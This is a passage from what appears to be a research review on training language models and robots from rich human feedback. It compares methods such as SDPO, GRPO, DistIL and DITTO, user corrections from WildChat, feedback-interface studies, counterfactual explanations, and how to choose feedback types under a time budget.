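Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside. After 200 training steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed by these percentage points:

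| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO learned faster at first on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. Setting half the problems aside left only about 65 for training, few enough to memorise easily. But GRPO trained on the same 65 and still improved on the problems set aside.

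The science and tool-use tests had used separate questions for evaluation. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated them with Qwen3-8B, SDPO and GRPO were about equal on new questions from the subject used for training. But training with SDPO on one science lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Memorising a problem does no harm if the aim is to solve that one problem. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on individual programming problems that the model almost never solved. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for independent attempts by the untrained model and 36% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without training. This is the clearest evidence that error messages help, because the model has no correct solutions to learn from before its first success. But it rests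 on only nine problems, and the researchers had kept only problems that at least one of the three methods could solve.

### When moving towards a better teacher makes things worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, object to the way SDPO moves the student towards the self-teacher. They prove that a step can lower the student's average reward even if the self-teacher is better than the student. The proof uses a choice between three actions, and the following invented numbers show the same effect:

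| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 2% | 68% | 30% | 0.36 |
| Self-teacher | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Student after an SDPO step | 3.2% | 63.1% | 33.7% | 0.35 |
| Student after a DistIL step | 7.8% | 62.2% | 30% | 0.39 |

An idealised SDPO step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (self-teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)^η, with η = 0.1 here, and rescales them to add up to 1. The excellent action's probability starts so low that multiplying it by 1.4 adds little. Most of the probability taken from the mediocre action therefore goes to the bad one, although the self-teacher doesn't favour it. If the self-teacher never changed, repeated steps would eventually match the student's probabilities to the self-teacher's and the loss would be temporary, but SDPO's self-teacher changes during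 training.

Agrawal and colleagues instead minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where π_T is the self-teacher and π_θ the student. An idealised step then moves the student a tenth of the way along a straight line to the self-teacher, which raises the average reward whenever the self-teacher is better. Their method, DistIL, is a version of DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. DistIL can also learn from samples of what an expert would do, so in principle a human expert could take the self-teacher's place.

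They also object to how SDPO handles early mistakes. If the route planner takes a wrong turn and has to correct it three steps later, the student's and self-teacher's predictions may differ only at that later step. SDPO changes the probabilities there but doesn't penalize the wrong turn that led to it. DistIL adds the later difference to the loss for the earlier choice.

On LiveCodeBench, again with feedback from test software, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. This experiment followed SDPO in using public tests for training and private tests for evaluation, so it doesn't answer the objection of Adhinarta and colleagues. In a separate test, DistIL trained on 738 very hard maths problems with reference solutions as feedback. GRPO learned nothing from these problems because the model never solved one. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were not in the training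 set, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with one model and 1.4 with another. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that AIME has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three points.

### Criticism of social behaviour

Test software can report why a program crashed, but not why a remark was rude. Sun and colleagues trained a model called DITTO to simulate people, such as chatbot users, characters in novels and pupils who make typical maths mistakes. The model writes a draft, an AI judge scores and critiques it, and the model uses the critique to write a second version. For example, in a haggling scene, the judge criticised the model for its cutting language and for never proposing terms that the buyer could accept. The judge also scores the second version, and GRPO then trains the model on both versions together so that it learns to do without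 the critique.

DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model. GRPO scored higher on two tasks, role-playing literary characters and simulating pupils' mistakes. Sun and colleagues usually tested on 100 examples per task, so the 0.02 gap on simulating pupils' mistakes amounts to about two examples.

SDPO collapsed on most measures in the haggling scenes and other social tests. It did better when combined with GRPO, but still worse than DITTO. One likely reason is that DITTO scores the second version before learning from it, while SDPO moves towards the self-teacher without checking whether the critique helped. However, GPT-5-nano was the judge in both training and evaluation for most of the tasks, including the social tests, so part of DITTO's improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

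### Corrections from real users

People already criticise language models every day without being paid to. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the users' messages, people tried again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

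Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such messages. The model rewrote each criticised answer using the user's comment, and training then made the rewrite more likely than the original. Real users had written the criticism in response to answers from OpenAI's models. To avoid training on those answers, the researchers replaced them with new ones written by Llama. A complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too long might therefore be paired with a short answer from Llama.

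For maths, the researchers found no public collection of real conversations, so they simulated users who said only which step seemed wrong, based on errors that human annotators had located for an earlier dataset. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The annotators didn't have to explain or correct the errors, so human feedback that took fairly little effort was enough in this case.

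*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied SDPO to WildChat, using the user's next message as feedback. If a user asks for a yes or no, receives "YES, water is wet" and replies "I said YES or NO only", training makes the extra words less probable. The model was trained on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback.

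With Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With conversations picked at random, the figures were 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance on hard maths and programming prompts fell slightly. Imitating the logged answers made a smaller model much worse, so the gains didn't come from copying them. In further tests with feedback from simulated users, the model adapted to one user's taste within 50 messages.

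Real people wrote this feedback, unlike in most of the other recent studies. But the users were trying to get an answer, not to train a model. The gains on the standard tests were small, and some of the results relied on AI judges.

### Misread comments, revealed answers and wrong critiques

A correct comment helps little if the model can't connect it to the mistake. Even the route planner, told that the floor ahead is wet, has to infer that "straight" was the wrong word. In a long calculation, "the result is too large" may leave hundreds of places where the mistake could be. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites evidence that finding an error can take explicit reasoning. SDPO's self-teacher only assigns probabilities to the words already written, without reasoning in this way. If it misses the mistake, it can give the faulty step a high probability. A model that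 writes a second version has a chance to work out what the comment means.

Feedback that reveals the answer causes a different problem. Suppose the left corridor is wet in half of the training buildings and the right one in the other half, and the feedback always reveals which one is wet. With the feedback, the model chooses the dry corridor 95% of the time and almost never writes "check the floor first". Without it, the model can't match its choice to the building, so it chooses each corridor about half the time. It has also stopped checking the floor, which was the only way to find out which corridor was dry.

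*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes failures in mathematics to this kind of averaging. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the student learns to rely on cues tied to the revealed answer instead of learning to reason. By the bit count used earlier, a complete solution contains more information than a hint, but much of it may apply only to that one problem.

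Researchers disagree about whether short answers are better, possibly because a model that answers briefly may no longer check its work. Hübotter and colleagues counted it as an advantage that SDPO's answers to the science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In their example, GRPO's answer contained "Wait" 25 times and was wrong, while SDPO's was one-seventh as long and right. But Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which self-distillation removed words such as "wait" and "perhaps" and the model became worse at correcting itself. According to Robert and Qader, accuracy fell by up to 17% in models that had already learned to reason at length.

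Sometimes the revealed answer makes no difference. In OPSD, a method similar to SDPO, the self-teacher sees a reference solution to each maths problem. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced it with the solution to a different problem, or removed it. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three competitions was 63.1% before training. After training, it was 65.0% with the right solution, 65.1% with another problem's solution and 65.3% with none, so the content of the solution didn't produce the small gain. The same check would be useful in any study that credits an improvement to rich feedback.

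A wrong critique is dangerous because SDPO has no other information to check it against. If the trainer says the floor is wet when it is dry, "straight" still gets an advantage of −2.08. A trainer who regularly mistakes shiny floors for wet ones will teach the robot to avoid shiny floors. Adding GRPO's advantage brings in the actual reward. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, this helped the weakest Qwen3 model, which used feedback least reliably, but slightly hurt stronger ones. RLSD, one of the methods that *DemoPSD* reviews, uses the self-teacher only to decide how much to change each token's probability.

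Users can also give bad feedback on purpose. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, follow-up messages unrelated to the previous answer had advantages close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from them. But a message that pushes the model towards unsafe answers is related to the previous answer, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from honest criticism. Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. This protects the model from some harmful requests, but it can also discard a valid correction if the reward model wrongly scores it lower.

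## Getting richer feedback from people, and what it costs them

Most of the studies so far fixed in advance what kind of feedback people could give. A trainer who wants to give a different kind may try to express it with whatever button is available.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes how 18 people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Participants could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. If they clicked on an object first, such as the bowl, the reward was about that object. The instructions said that they could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do.

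Even so, many participants used rewards to tell Sophie what to do. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. There was nothing about it to praise yet, so they apparently wanted Sophie to pick it up. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used.

The learning program ignored the clicks on objects and treated every reward as feedback on Sophie's last action. Suppose all of Sophie's Q-values are zero, Sophie turns to face the shelf, and the trainer gives the bowl a reward of 1. With the study's learning rate of 0.3, the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. Many participants noticed that object rewards had no special effect and stopped using them, so an observer who saw only the end of a session might have concluded that people have little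 feedback to give about objects.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped criticizing it because it didn't visibly react. This is a problem for an agent that adds up its rewards. If 70% of rewards are +1 and the rest are −1, the average reward is 0.4, so the agent may collect more reward by delaying than by finishing the cake. TAMER avoids this problem because it doesn't add up future rewards.

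### When the agent seems to ignore the trainer

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared criticism with advice. Participants spoke to two agents that had to find an injured person in a small maze and bring them to the exit without touching radiation. One agent learned from comments such as "good" and "bad", and the other took directions such as "move right".

According to the slides *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, by Feigh and Krening, the 24 participants had little or no experience of machine learning. Each trained both agents, in balanced order, until they were satisfied or gave up. They then rated their frustration, how intelligent the agent seemed, how well it performed, how quickly it followed their input and how well they understood it. They rated the agent that took advice as less frustrating and more intelligent. One participant said of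 the other agent, "I felt powerless to direct future actions". Others didn't understand what it did with their comments, or wanted to give it more complex help.

The two agents also differed in how they used feedback. The advice agent followed advice immediately and kept moving in the advised direction for several steps. It also stored the advice for every square it crossed and followed it again on later visits, unless the trainer replaced it. The frustration could therefore have come from the slow, invisible effect of criticism rather than from criticism itself.

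A second study, also with 24 people, supports this explanation. All four agents took the same spoken directions, "left", "right", "up" and "down". One followed each direction for five steps, one followed it for a single step, one obeyed only some of the time, and one waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The five-step agent also earned more reward than the delayed and unreliable agents, in less time and with less input.

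So a trainer's frustration depends on how the agent responds as well as on the type of feedback. An agent that learns slowly from excellent corrections could annoy people more than one that reacts visibly to marks. The maze also made advice easy to give, since participants could see all of it and usually knew the best route. As in the test by Bignold and colleagues, where the task was to drive a car out of a valley, nobody had to advise on a problem they couldn't solve.

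### Is a score the cheapest thing to ask for?

The usual argument for scores is that they take little effort. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four kinds of feedback in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021). They recruited 150 online workers and kept the data from 144, half of whom worked on a lunar lander game and half on image captions. Each worker answered five questions for each kind of feedback.

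| Kind of feedback | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land the craft using the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one flight | Thumbs up or down for one caption |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

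In both tasks, participants said that evaluating took the most mental effort, was the most frustrating and was the hardest to use. It also took the longest. Koppol and colleagues class giving a score (scalar feedback) as categorizing rather than evaluating, and it was among the easiest kinds of feedback.

The lander task shows that giving a demonstration can be about as easy as giving a score. People did not take significantly longer to fly the lander than to score someone else's flight, were about as confident in the result, and on the whole liked flying best. Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers. They suggest that people flying the lander don't consider every possible flight, just as people writing a caption don't go through every word they know.

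Another measure of effort gave different results. While they worked, participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower reactions counted as a sign of heavier mental load. By this measure, flying was more demanding than marking a flight. In the caption task, people reacted fastest during evaluating, even though they had called it the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suspect that the extra time people spent on those questions gave them more time to watch the circle.

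The effort an answer takes matters only in relation to what the agent learns from it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes good-or-bad ratings as fast and undemanding, but notes that an agent needs more of them. At the junction with four exits, naming the right one gives the agent 2 bits of information, while a good-or-bad rating gives it 0.81 bits on average. If the trainer makes no mistakes, the agent therefore learns more per minute from named exits, unless naming one takes more than about 2.5 times as long as giving a rating. Koppol and colleagues' result makes it plausible that naming an exit often takes less time than that.

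Two tasks can't establish this in general, though. Almost anyone can caption a photograph, and the lander had only four controls. Someone who can recognise a bad result may still find it slow or impossible to demonstrate how to move a seven-joint robot arm or dose a drug. The study also measured how people felt about giving feedback and didn't train an agent on it, so a participant who crashed the lander could still count as having found demonstrations easy.

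Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same family as evaluating, but the only task they tested from that family was marking the best part, so their study provides less evidence about corrections than it seems to. To correct a run, a trainer has to find the step where it went wrong, which resembles the least popular task, and then say what should have happened, which resembles one of the most popular. The results don't show which part would matter more to trainers.

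Comparisons can also be slow and tiring. In the lander task they took longer than marks or demonstrations. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked people with paralysis about their preferences for an assistive robot, using videos of the robot at work. A full set of comparisons would have needed 153 answers. Participants gave about 41 in 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. When participants could comment in their own words instead, they used between 4 and 226 words, averaging 73. By contrast, the eight people who rated clips for Kharyal and colleagues generally didn't find it difficult.

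A better interface can help people give more useful feedback in the same amount of time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work 21 minutes with each of two tools. One showed pairs of runs. The other let them compare groups of runs and search the available runs for useful comparisons. Policies trained with the second tool earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the first, and were better in seven of the ten sessions. Giving both tools equal time is a fairer test than matching the number of answers, although experts may be unusually good at finding useful comparisons.

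### Designing the interface

The framework by Metz and colleagues that sorts feedback into evaluating, instructing and describing has nine dimensions in all, drawn from a survey of 141 papers. Here are seven of them, applied to a "bad" button and a spoken correction:

| Dimension | "Bad" (button) | "You should have gone right" (spoken) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate | Instruct |
| Form of expression | Explicit, since the button has one meaning | Implicit, since a program must interpret the words |
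| Relation | One action by itself | One action compared with another |
| Level of content | This case | This case |
| Actuality | What the robot did | What it could have done |
| Time span | One step | One step |
| Size of the choice set | Two marks | Every exit |

(The two remarks have the same level of content and cover the same time span, while "Wet floors are dangerous" would differ from them on both.) The remaining dimensions are whether the feedback is the agent's only source of reward and whether the trainer volunteers it or gives it on request.

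Asking people for feedback can wear them out. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions left people bored and frustrated, and some lost track of what they were teaching. But if trainers give feedback only when they want to, the designer has to decide how to interpret silence. Metz and colleagues suggest that it can signal agreement, whereas TAMER ignores it. People who volunteer feedback also choose what to comment on, so an agent may get a lot of feedback on dramatic failures and little on ordinary driving.

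The framework also lists seven qualities of good feedback, which conflict with each other. Feedback should let people express what they mean, take little effort, and have a clear meaning that depends as little as possible on context. It should also be consistent, unbiased and informative. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed runs to be the most consistent, followed by corrections and then demonstrations made without any reference, because each gives the trainer more possibilities to choose from than the last. That freedom also makes richer feedback informative. They base these expectations on the literature and don't test them on people as part of the framework.

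*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software that lets experimenters switch different kinds of feedback on or off and record how people use them. Trainers can rate a run with a slider, drag several runs into order, replace an action, demonstrate a new run or paint over the important parts of an image. Metz and colleagues had not evaluated the system in a large user study when they published the paper.

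**Replacing an action.** In RLHF-Blender, the trainer scrolls through a recorded run, stops where the agent made a mistake and enters a better action. The trainer has to know both which action was the mistake and what the agent should have done instead. They may correct the step where the trouble became visible instead of the earlier one that caused it. For example, if the robot slips in the corridor, the trainer may be right that it should have slowed down, but the better correction is to turn right at the junction.

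To build a counterfactual state, a trainer has to rearrange the scene, as people did in the earlier study when they moved a laptop out of a robot arm's way. RLHF-Blender's dragging feature doesn't allow this because it only ranks runs. The trainer needs to know what would have made the robot's action acceptable, but not what the right action was. The main danger is changing too much. If a trainer mops up the water and also removes the yellow sign, the robot can't learn which change mattered.

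Editing a whole run lets people fix several steps together, but the system has to work out what would have happened after each change. In Callaghan (2023), *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, 11 people taught a lunar lander and a program that places pizza toppings, using corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and marks. Finding suitable flights took minutes per question, so Callaghan used 2,200 flights prepared in advance. The lander learned less well from people than it had from simulated trainers. Simulated trainers restricted to the same 2,200 flights had similar trouble, so the limited choice of flights probably caused the problem, not the people.

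**Selecting objects** requires the trainer to know what matters for the decision, and errors occur when the trainer leaves something out or the software fails to detect it. Marking the parts of an image that justify a caption was the slowest and most frustrating task in Koppol and colleagues' caption test. EXPAND may have avoided much of that work because its trainers mostly only had to delete boxes that the software had already drawn.

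**Speaking or typing.** Ordinary language is the easiest feedback for trainers to give, because they can say whatever they know. Most of the errors arise in converting their words into a signal the agent can use. In Krening and Feigh's test, speech recognition software turned the words into text, and a second program sorted the comments into positive and negative. The second program had been trained on film reviews, which rarely use words from the task, such as "radiation". Even with an accurate transcript, it can be unclear whether "not that way" refers to the last step or the whole route.

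### Showing trainers what the agent has learned

Trainers can give better feedback if they know what the agent has learned incorrectly, but their own impression may be unreliable. In Callaghan's pizza task, 8 of the 11 participants at least somewhat agreed that one version of the agent had learned, and 6 at least somewhat agreed that the other had, although the two learned about equally well. The agent could instead show people what it has not learned well. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm shows people which feature it is uncertain about before requesting a demonstration.

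Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing people what a learned reward favours by displaying part of a run next to an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward has no penalty for slipping. Going straight earns 8 over two steps, an average of 4 per step, while going right earns 5 over five steps, an average of 1. A trainer who sees these scores knows the reward is wrong before the robot has slipped.

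To pick useful pairs, Wehner and colleagues score each one on six criteria and add up the scores with adjustable weights:

- The two rewards should differ clearly.
- The runs should otherwise be similar.
- Each pair should add something new to the pairs already shown.
- The alternative should begin at an important decision.
- It should be something the agent might realistically do.
- Both runs should be short.

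One search method builds the alternative step by step and tries many continuations. A quicker one deviates from the original run three times and then follows the agent's policy.

A neural network stood in for the person in this study, so it can't show whether people understood the reward any better. An agent rescued people from a simulated burning building, and its reward was learned from 1,000 expert runs. The network was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and then predicted the rewards of new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. The network learned more from pairs found by the more thorough search than from those found by the quicker method, and much less from random pairs.

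The stand-in is a particularly poor guide to how long or complicated an explanation should be. Giving more weight to short runs hardly helped the network, but a network can compare 46 features at once and a person can't. Wehner and colleagues make this point and call for a study with people.

The pairs also have a limitation that would affect people as well as the network. Because both runs start in the same state, the trainer can see that the reward is higher for the wet corridor, but not whether water has no effect on the reward or is outweighed by speed. To find out, they would need to see the same corridor with a dry floor. *RewardExplainer* (2026) runs this kind of check on reward models that score text. It proposes a reason for a score, has a language model add or remove the relevant feature in an answer, and tests whether the reward changes in the expected direction. A language model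 also judged the quality of these explanations, so this work too leaves open what people would learn from them.

There is better evidence that counterfactuals help people understand an agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites controlled user studies with this result. The 20 people who saw a household robot's failed and hypothetical successful runs also got better at identifying what had changed. But someone who understands why a robot acted as it did may still not know what its reward would favour in a new situation.

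### How good are people's counterfactuals?

After something goes wrong, people more readily imagine how it could have gone better than how it could have gone worse. This is convenient for training, because these "upward" counterfactuals were the more useful kind in Karalus and Lindner's simulations. But the trainer sees the flaws in what the robot did and only imagines the alternative. A route to the right, for example, may look better partly because nobody has watched the robot get stuck behind a closed door there.

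Hindsight makes the comparison even less fair, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the floor is only slightly damp and the chance of a slip is 5%. Going straight is worth −2 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.5, and going right is worth 5, so the robot should go straight. It will still slip in one run in 20. If the trainer comments only on those runs, and says "you should have gone right" each time, every correction favours the worse route. If the robot follows these corrections, it loses 1.5 points per run on average.

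Knox and Stone's argument for TAMER instead assumes a trainer who judges the decision by its risks, whether or not the robot slips. A system could encourage this by pausing the recording at the junction and asking for feedback before the outcome is visible. Estimating the risk without knowing the outcome is harder, but the feedback wouldn't depend on luck.

The reasons people give can be wrong too. A trainer may prefer the route on the right because it is quiet, but say they chose it because it is dry, which sounds more sensible. Methods that learn from reasons would then credit the wrong feature. The mushroom study couldn't have revealed this problem because people applied a rule they were given. One possible check is to change the feature the trainer named, here by making both routes dry, and ask again. If the trainer still chooses the route on the right, dryness can't be the whole reason.

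These errors are hard to fit into the usual model of a trainer, in which one number, β, says how reliably people choose what they prefer. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that treating people as unbiased apart from random noise is too simple. Metz and colleagues suggest in *RLHF-Blender* that β could at least vary with the circumstances:

$$\beta = \alpha_{\text{type}}\,\beta_{\text{type}} + \alpha_{\text{task}}\,\beta_{\text{task}} + \alpha_{\text{progress}}\,\beta_{\text{progress}} + \dots$$

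Each β on the right is an estimate of how reliable people are with that type of feedback, on that task or at that stage of training, and each α is a weight. Experimenters could estimate these numbers by asking for feedback in cases where they already know the true reward, and could repeat the check during a session as people tire or learn. The robot could then give less weight to a tired trainer's feedback. This wouldn't help with hindsight, because a trainer who says "you should have gone right" after every slip is consistent, and a robot that measures reliability by consistency would give that trainer's feedback more weight.

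## Choosing what to ask for under a fixed budget

Someone with half an hour to train the delivery robot can spend it on marks, comparisons, corrections or a mixture. The budget is the half hour, not the number of answers, so what counts is how much each kind of feedback teaches per minute. If Δ_f is the expected improvement from the next piece of feedback of type *f*, and c_f is its cost to the trainer, the best type to ask for is the one with the highest value of

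$$\frac{\Delta_f}{c_f}$$

A designer can measure the budget in seconds, money or effort, provided the unit is the same for every type of feedback. Improvement is harder to measure. The designer can use the extra reward an agent earns after training, or bits of information as a rough substitute. Budget use and improvement both refer to the next piece of feedback, because the agent usually learns less from the hundredth mark at one junction than from the first, so the best type can change during training.

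### When an explained mark is worth the extra time

In the human test of EXPAND, trainers gave 2,405 plain marks or 2,026 marks with boxes around the relevant objects in 30 minutes. A mark with boxes therefore took 2,405 / 2,026 ≈ 1.19 times as long, so it is worth asking for only if the agent learns at least 1.19 times as much from it. The ratio is the same whether Guan and colleagues counted judgements or video frames, as long as each judgement covered the same number of frames.

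In their simulated tests on Pixel-Taxi and Pong, agents needed about 35% less feedback when it included boxes, so each explained mark was worth about 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54 plain ones. The boxes made no difference in Montezuma's Revenge. The table shows how much half an hour of feedback would teach an agent, depending on how long each explained mark takes, with the value of 2,405 plain marks set to 1.

| Time per explained mark (plain mark = 1) | Explained marks in 30 minutes | Learning if each teaches 1.54 times as much | Learning if each teaches the same |
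|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 2,026 | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| 1.54 | 1,562 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1,203 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 802 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

With a benefit of 1.54, plain marks become the better choice once an explained mark takes more than 1.54 times as long as a plain one. If the counts are of frames at 20 frames a second, a plain mark took about 27 seconds and drawing the boxes added about 5. Trainers could then spend up to 14 seconds on the boxes before plain marks became the better choice. But most of those 27 seconds were presumably spent watching the recording. If a plain mark took only 5 seconds, spending another 5 on boxes would double the time, and plain marks would be the better choice.

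The 1.54 figure comes from simulated trainers, and agents may learn less from boxes drawn by people. But agents in the human test learned better with boxes in the same 30 minutes, so explained marks exceeded the 1.19 threshold in that test.

### Picking the most informative question

A designer can find a figure like 1.54 only by training many agents. A system that has to choose its next question during training needs an estimate in advance, and the model of feedback as a choice provides one. Suppose b(r) is the probability the robot gives to reward function *r*, and p(c | r) is the probability that a trainer with that reward would give answer *c*. The expected information from a question is

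$$\mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(c \mid r')\,b(r')}\right]$$

The fraction compares how likely an answer is under one reward with how likely it is on average, given everything the robot believes. If an answer is equally likely under every reward, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the robot learns nothing about the reward from that answer. The robot computes the average logarithm for each question it could ask and picks the question with the highest average or, if some questions use more of the budget than others, the highest average per unit of budget.

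The researchers who proposed the model tested a simplified version of this rule on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for training and four for evaluation. The unknown reward gave a weight to each of the three colour channels. For each of 50 true rewards, a simulated trainer answered ten questions without error. At each step the robot asked for whichever demonstration or comparison it predicted would leave the fewest candidate rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, while comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The mixture left fewer candidate rewards and less regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that result in fewer questions than comparisons alone.

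The test somewhat favoured demonstrations because the rule scored a comparison by its least helpful possible answer and a demonstration by its average result. It also treated every question as requiring the same effort. A demonstration that takes ten times as long as a comparison would have to remove far more uncertainty to be the better choice.

### How the trainer's reliability changes the best question

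The order "demonstrations first, comparisons later" also depends on a trainer who makes few mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to one of 16 doors and has already ruled out 12 of them. The remaining four are equally likely. The right door is worth 1 point and every other door is worth 0. The robot can ask the trainer to lead it to the right door, or ask which of two remaining doors is better. The expected information, in bits, depends on the rationality parameter β:

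| β | Chance of being led to the right door | Comparison | Demonstration | Demonstration, if it takes three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.47 | 1.69 | 0.56 |

The last column divides the demonstration's information by three to make it comparable with one comparison. At β = 1, the trainer leads the robot to one of the 12 excluded doors about two-thirds of the time, and the robot then learns nothing. A comparison keeps the trainer away from those doors. At β = 5, the trainer's freedom becomes an advantage, because one demonstration can single out any of the four doors, while a comparison covers only two. At β = 2, the demonstration gives more information per question but the comparison gives more per minute, so the better choice depends on whether the budget limits questions or time.

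Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this pattern in simulated grid worlds, where comparisons gave more information when β was low and demonstrations gave more when it was high, even though the simulated trainer was equally reliable at both. They give the same explanation, that a careless demonstrator has many uninformative options to choose from.

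A system therefore needs an estimate of β before it can choose well, and it may need a different one for each type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by collecting a person's answers for known rewards and picking the value that makes those answers most probable. In their experiments, this took 20 answers per feedback type, five for each of four known rewards, and the robot then learned the unknown reward from only five. Collecting that many calibration answers could use up most of a small budget, unless the estimate carries over to later tasks.

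When β can only be estimated roughly, a low estimate is safer than a high one. Suppose the trainer picks an option that is one point worse than the best. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of at most e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 under the true reward. A robot that assumes β = 5 gives it at most e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007, so a single slip can lead it to nearly rule out the true reward. A robot that underestimates β learns more slowly but is less likely to become confident in a wrong reward.

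In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting β made learning from demonstrations more accurate and helped particularly when the robot chose between the two types. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues had deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls, so the study shows that reliability can differ between types, but not that demonstrations are usually less reliable. They also point out that the robot's choices did not account for the time and mental effort each question takes.

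In simulations, calibrating β improved learning from short-sighted people, but not from people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For the second group, the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on a known reward was a poor estimate for an unknown one.

### Few questions, endless questions and a second building

The size of the budget also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the space of possible rewards remains after a given number of queries. A simulated teacher that never errs answered between 1 and 20 random queries of each type on a small grid with two features. Demonstrations ruled out the most rewards at every budget, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of rewards,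 which comparisons came close to matching after about 15 to 20 queries.

With unlimited feedback of one type, comparisons are the most informative, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues prove that, in this case, comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than any of the other three, except in degenerate environments where two types imply the same constraints. The reversal applies to this ideal limit, which none of the budgets they tested reached.

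A demonstration compares the route shown with every alternative at once. If the delivery robot has 50 other routes from the mail room, one demonstration of the dry route shows that it is at least as good as all 50. But no number of such demonstrations reveals whether the wet corridor is worse than the stairs, because the trainer never shows either. A comparison ranks only two routes, but they can be any two, including two bad routes or two that start in different places. A complete set of comparisons ranks every route, which is useful when the dry route is closed and the robot has to choose between the corridor and the stairs.

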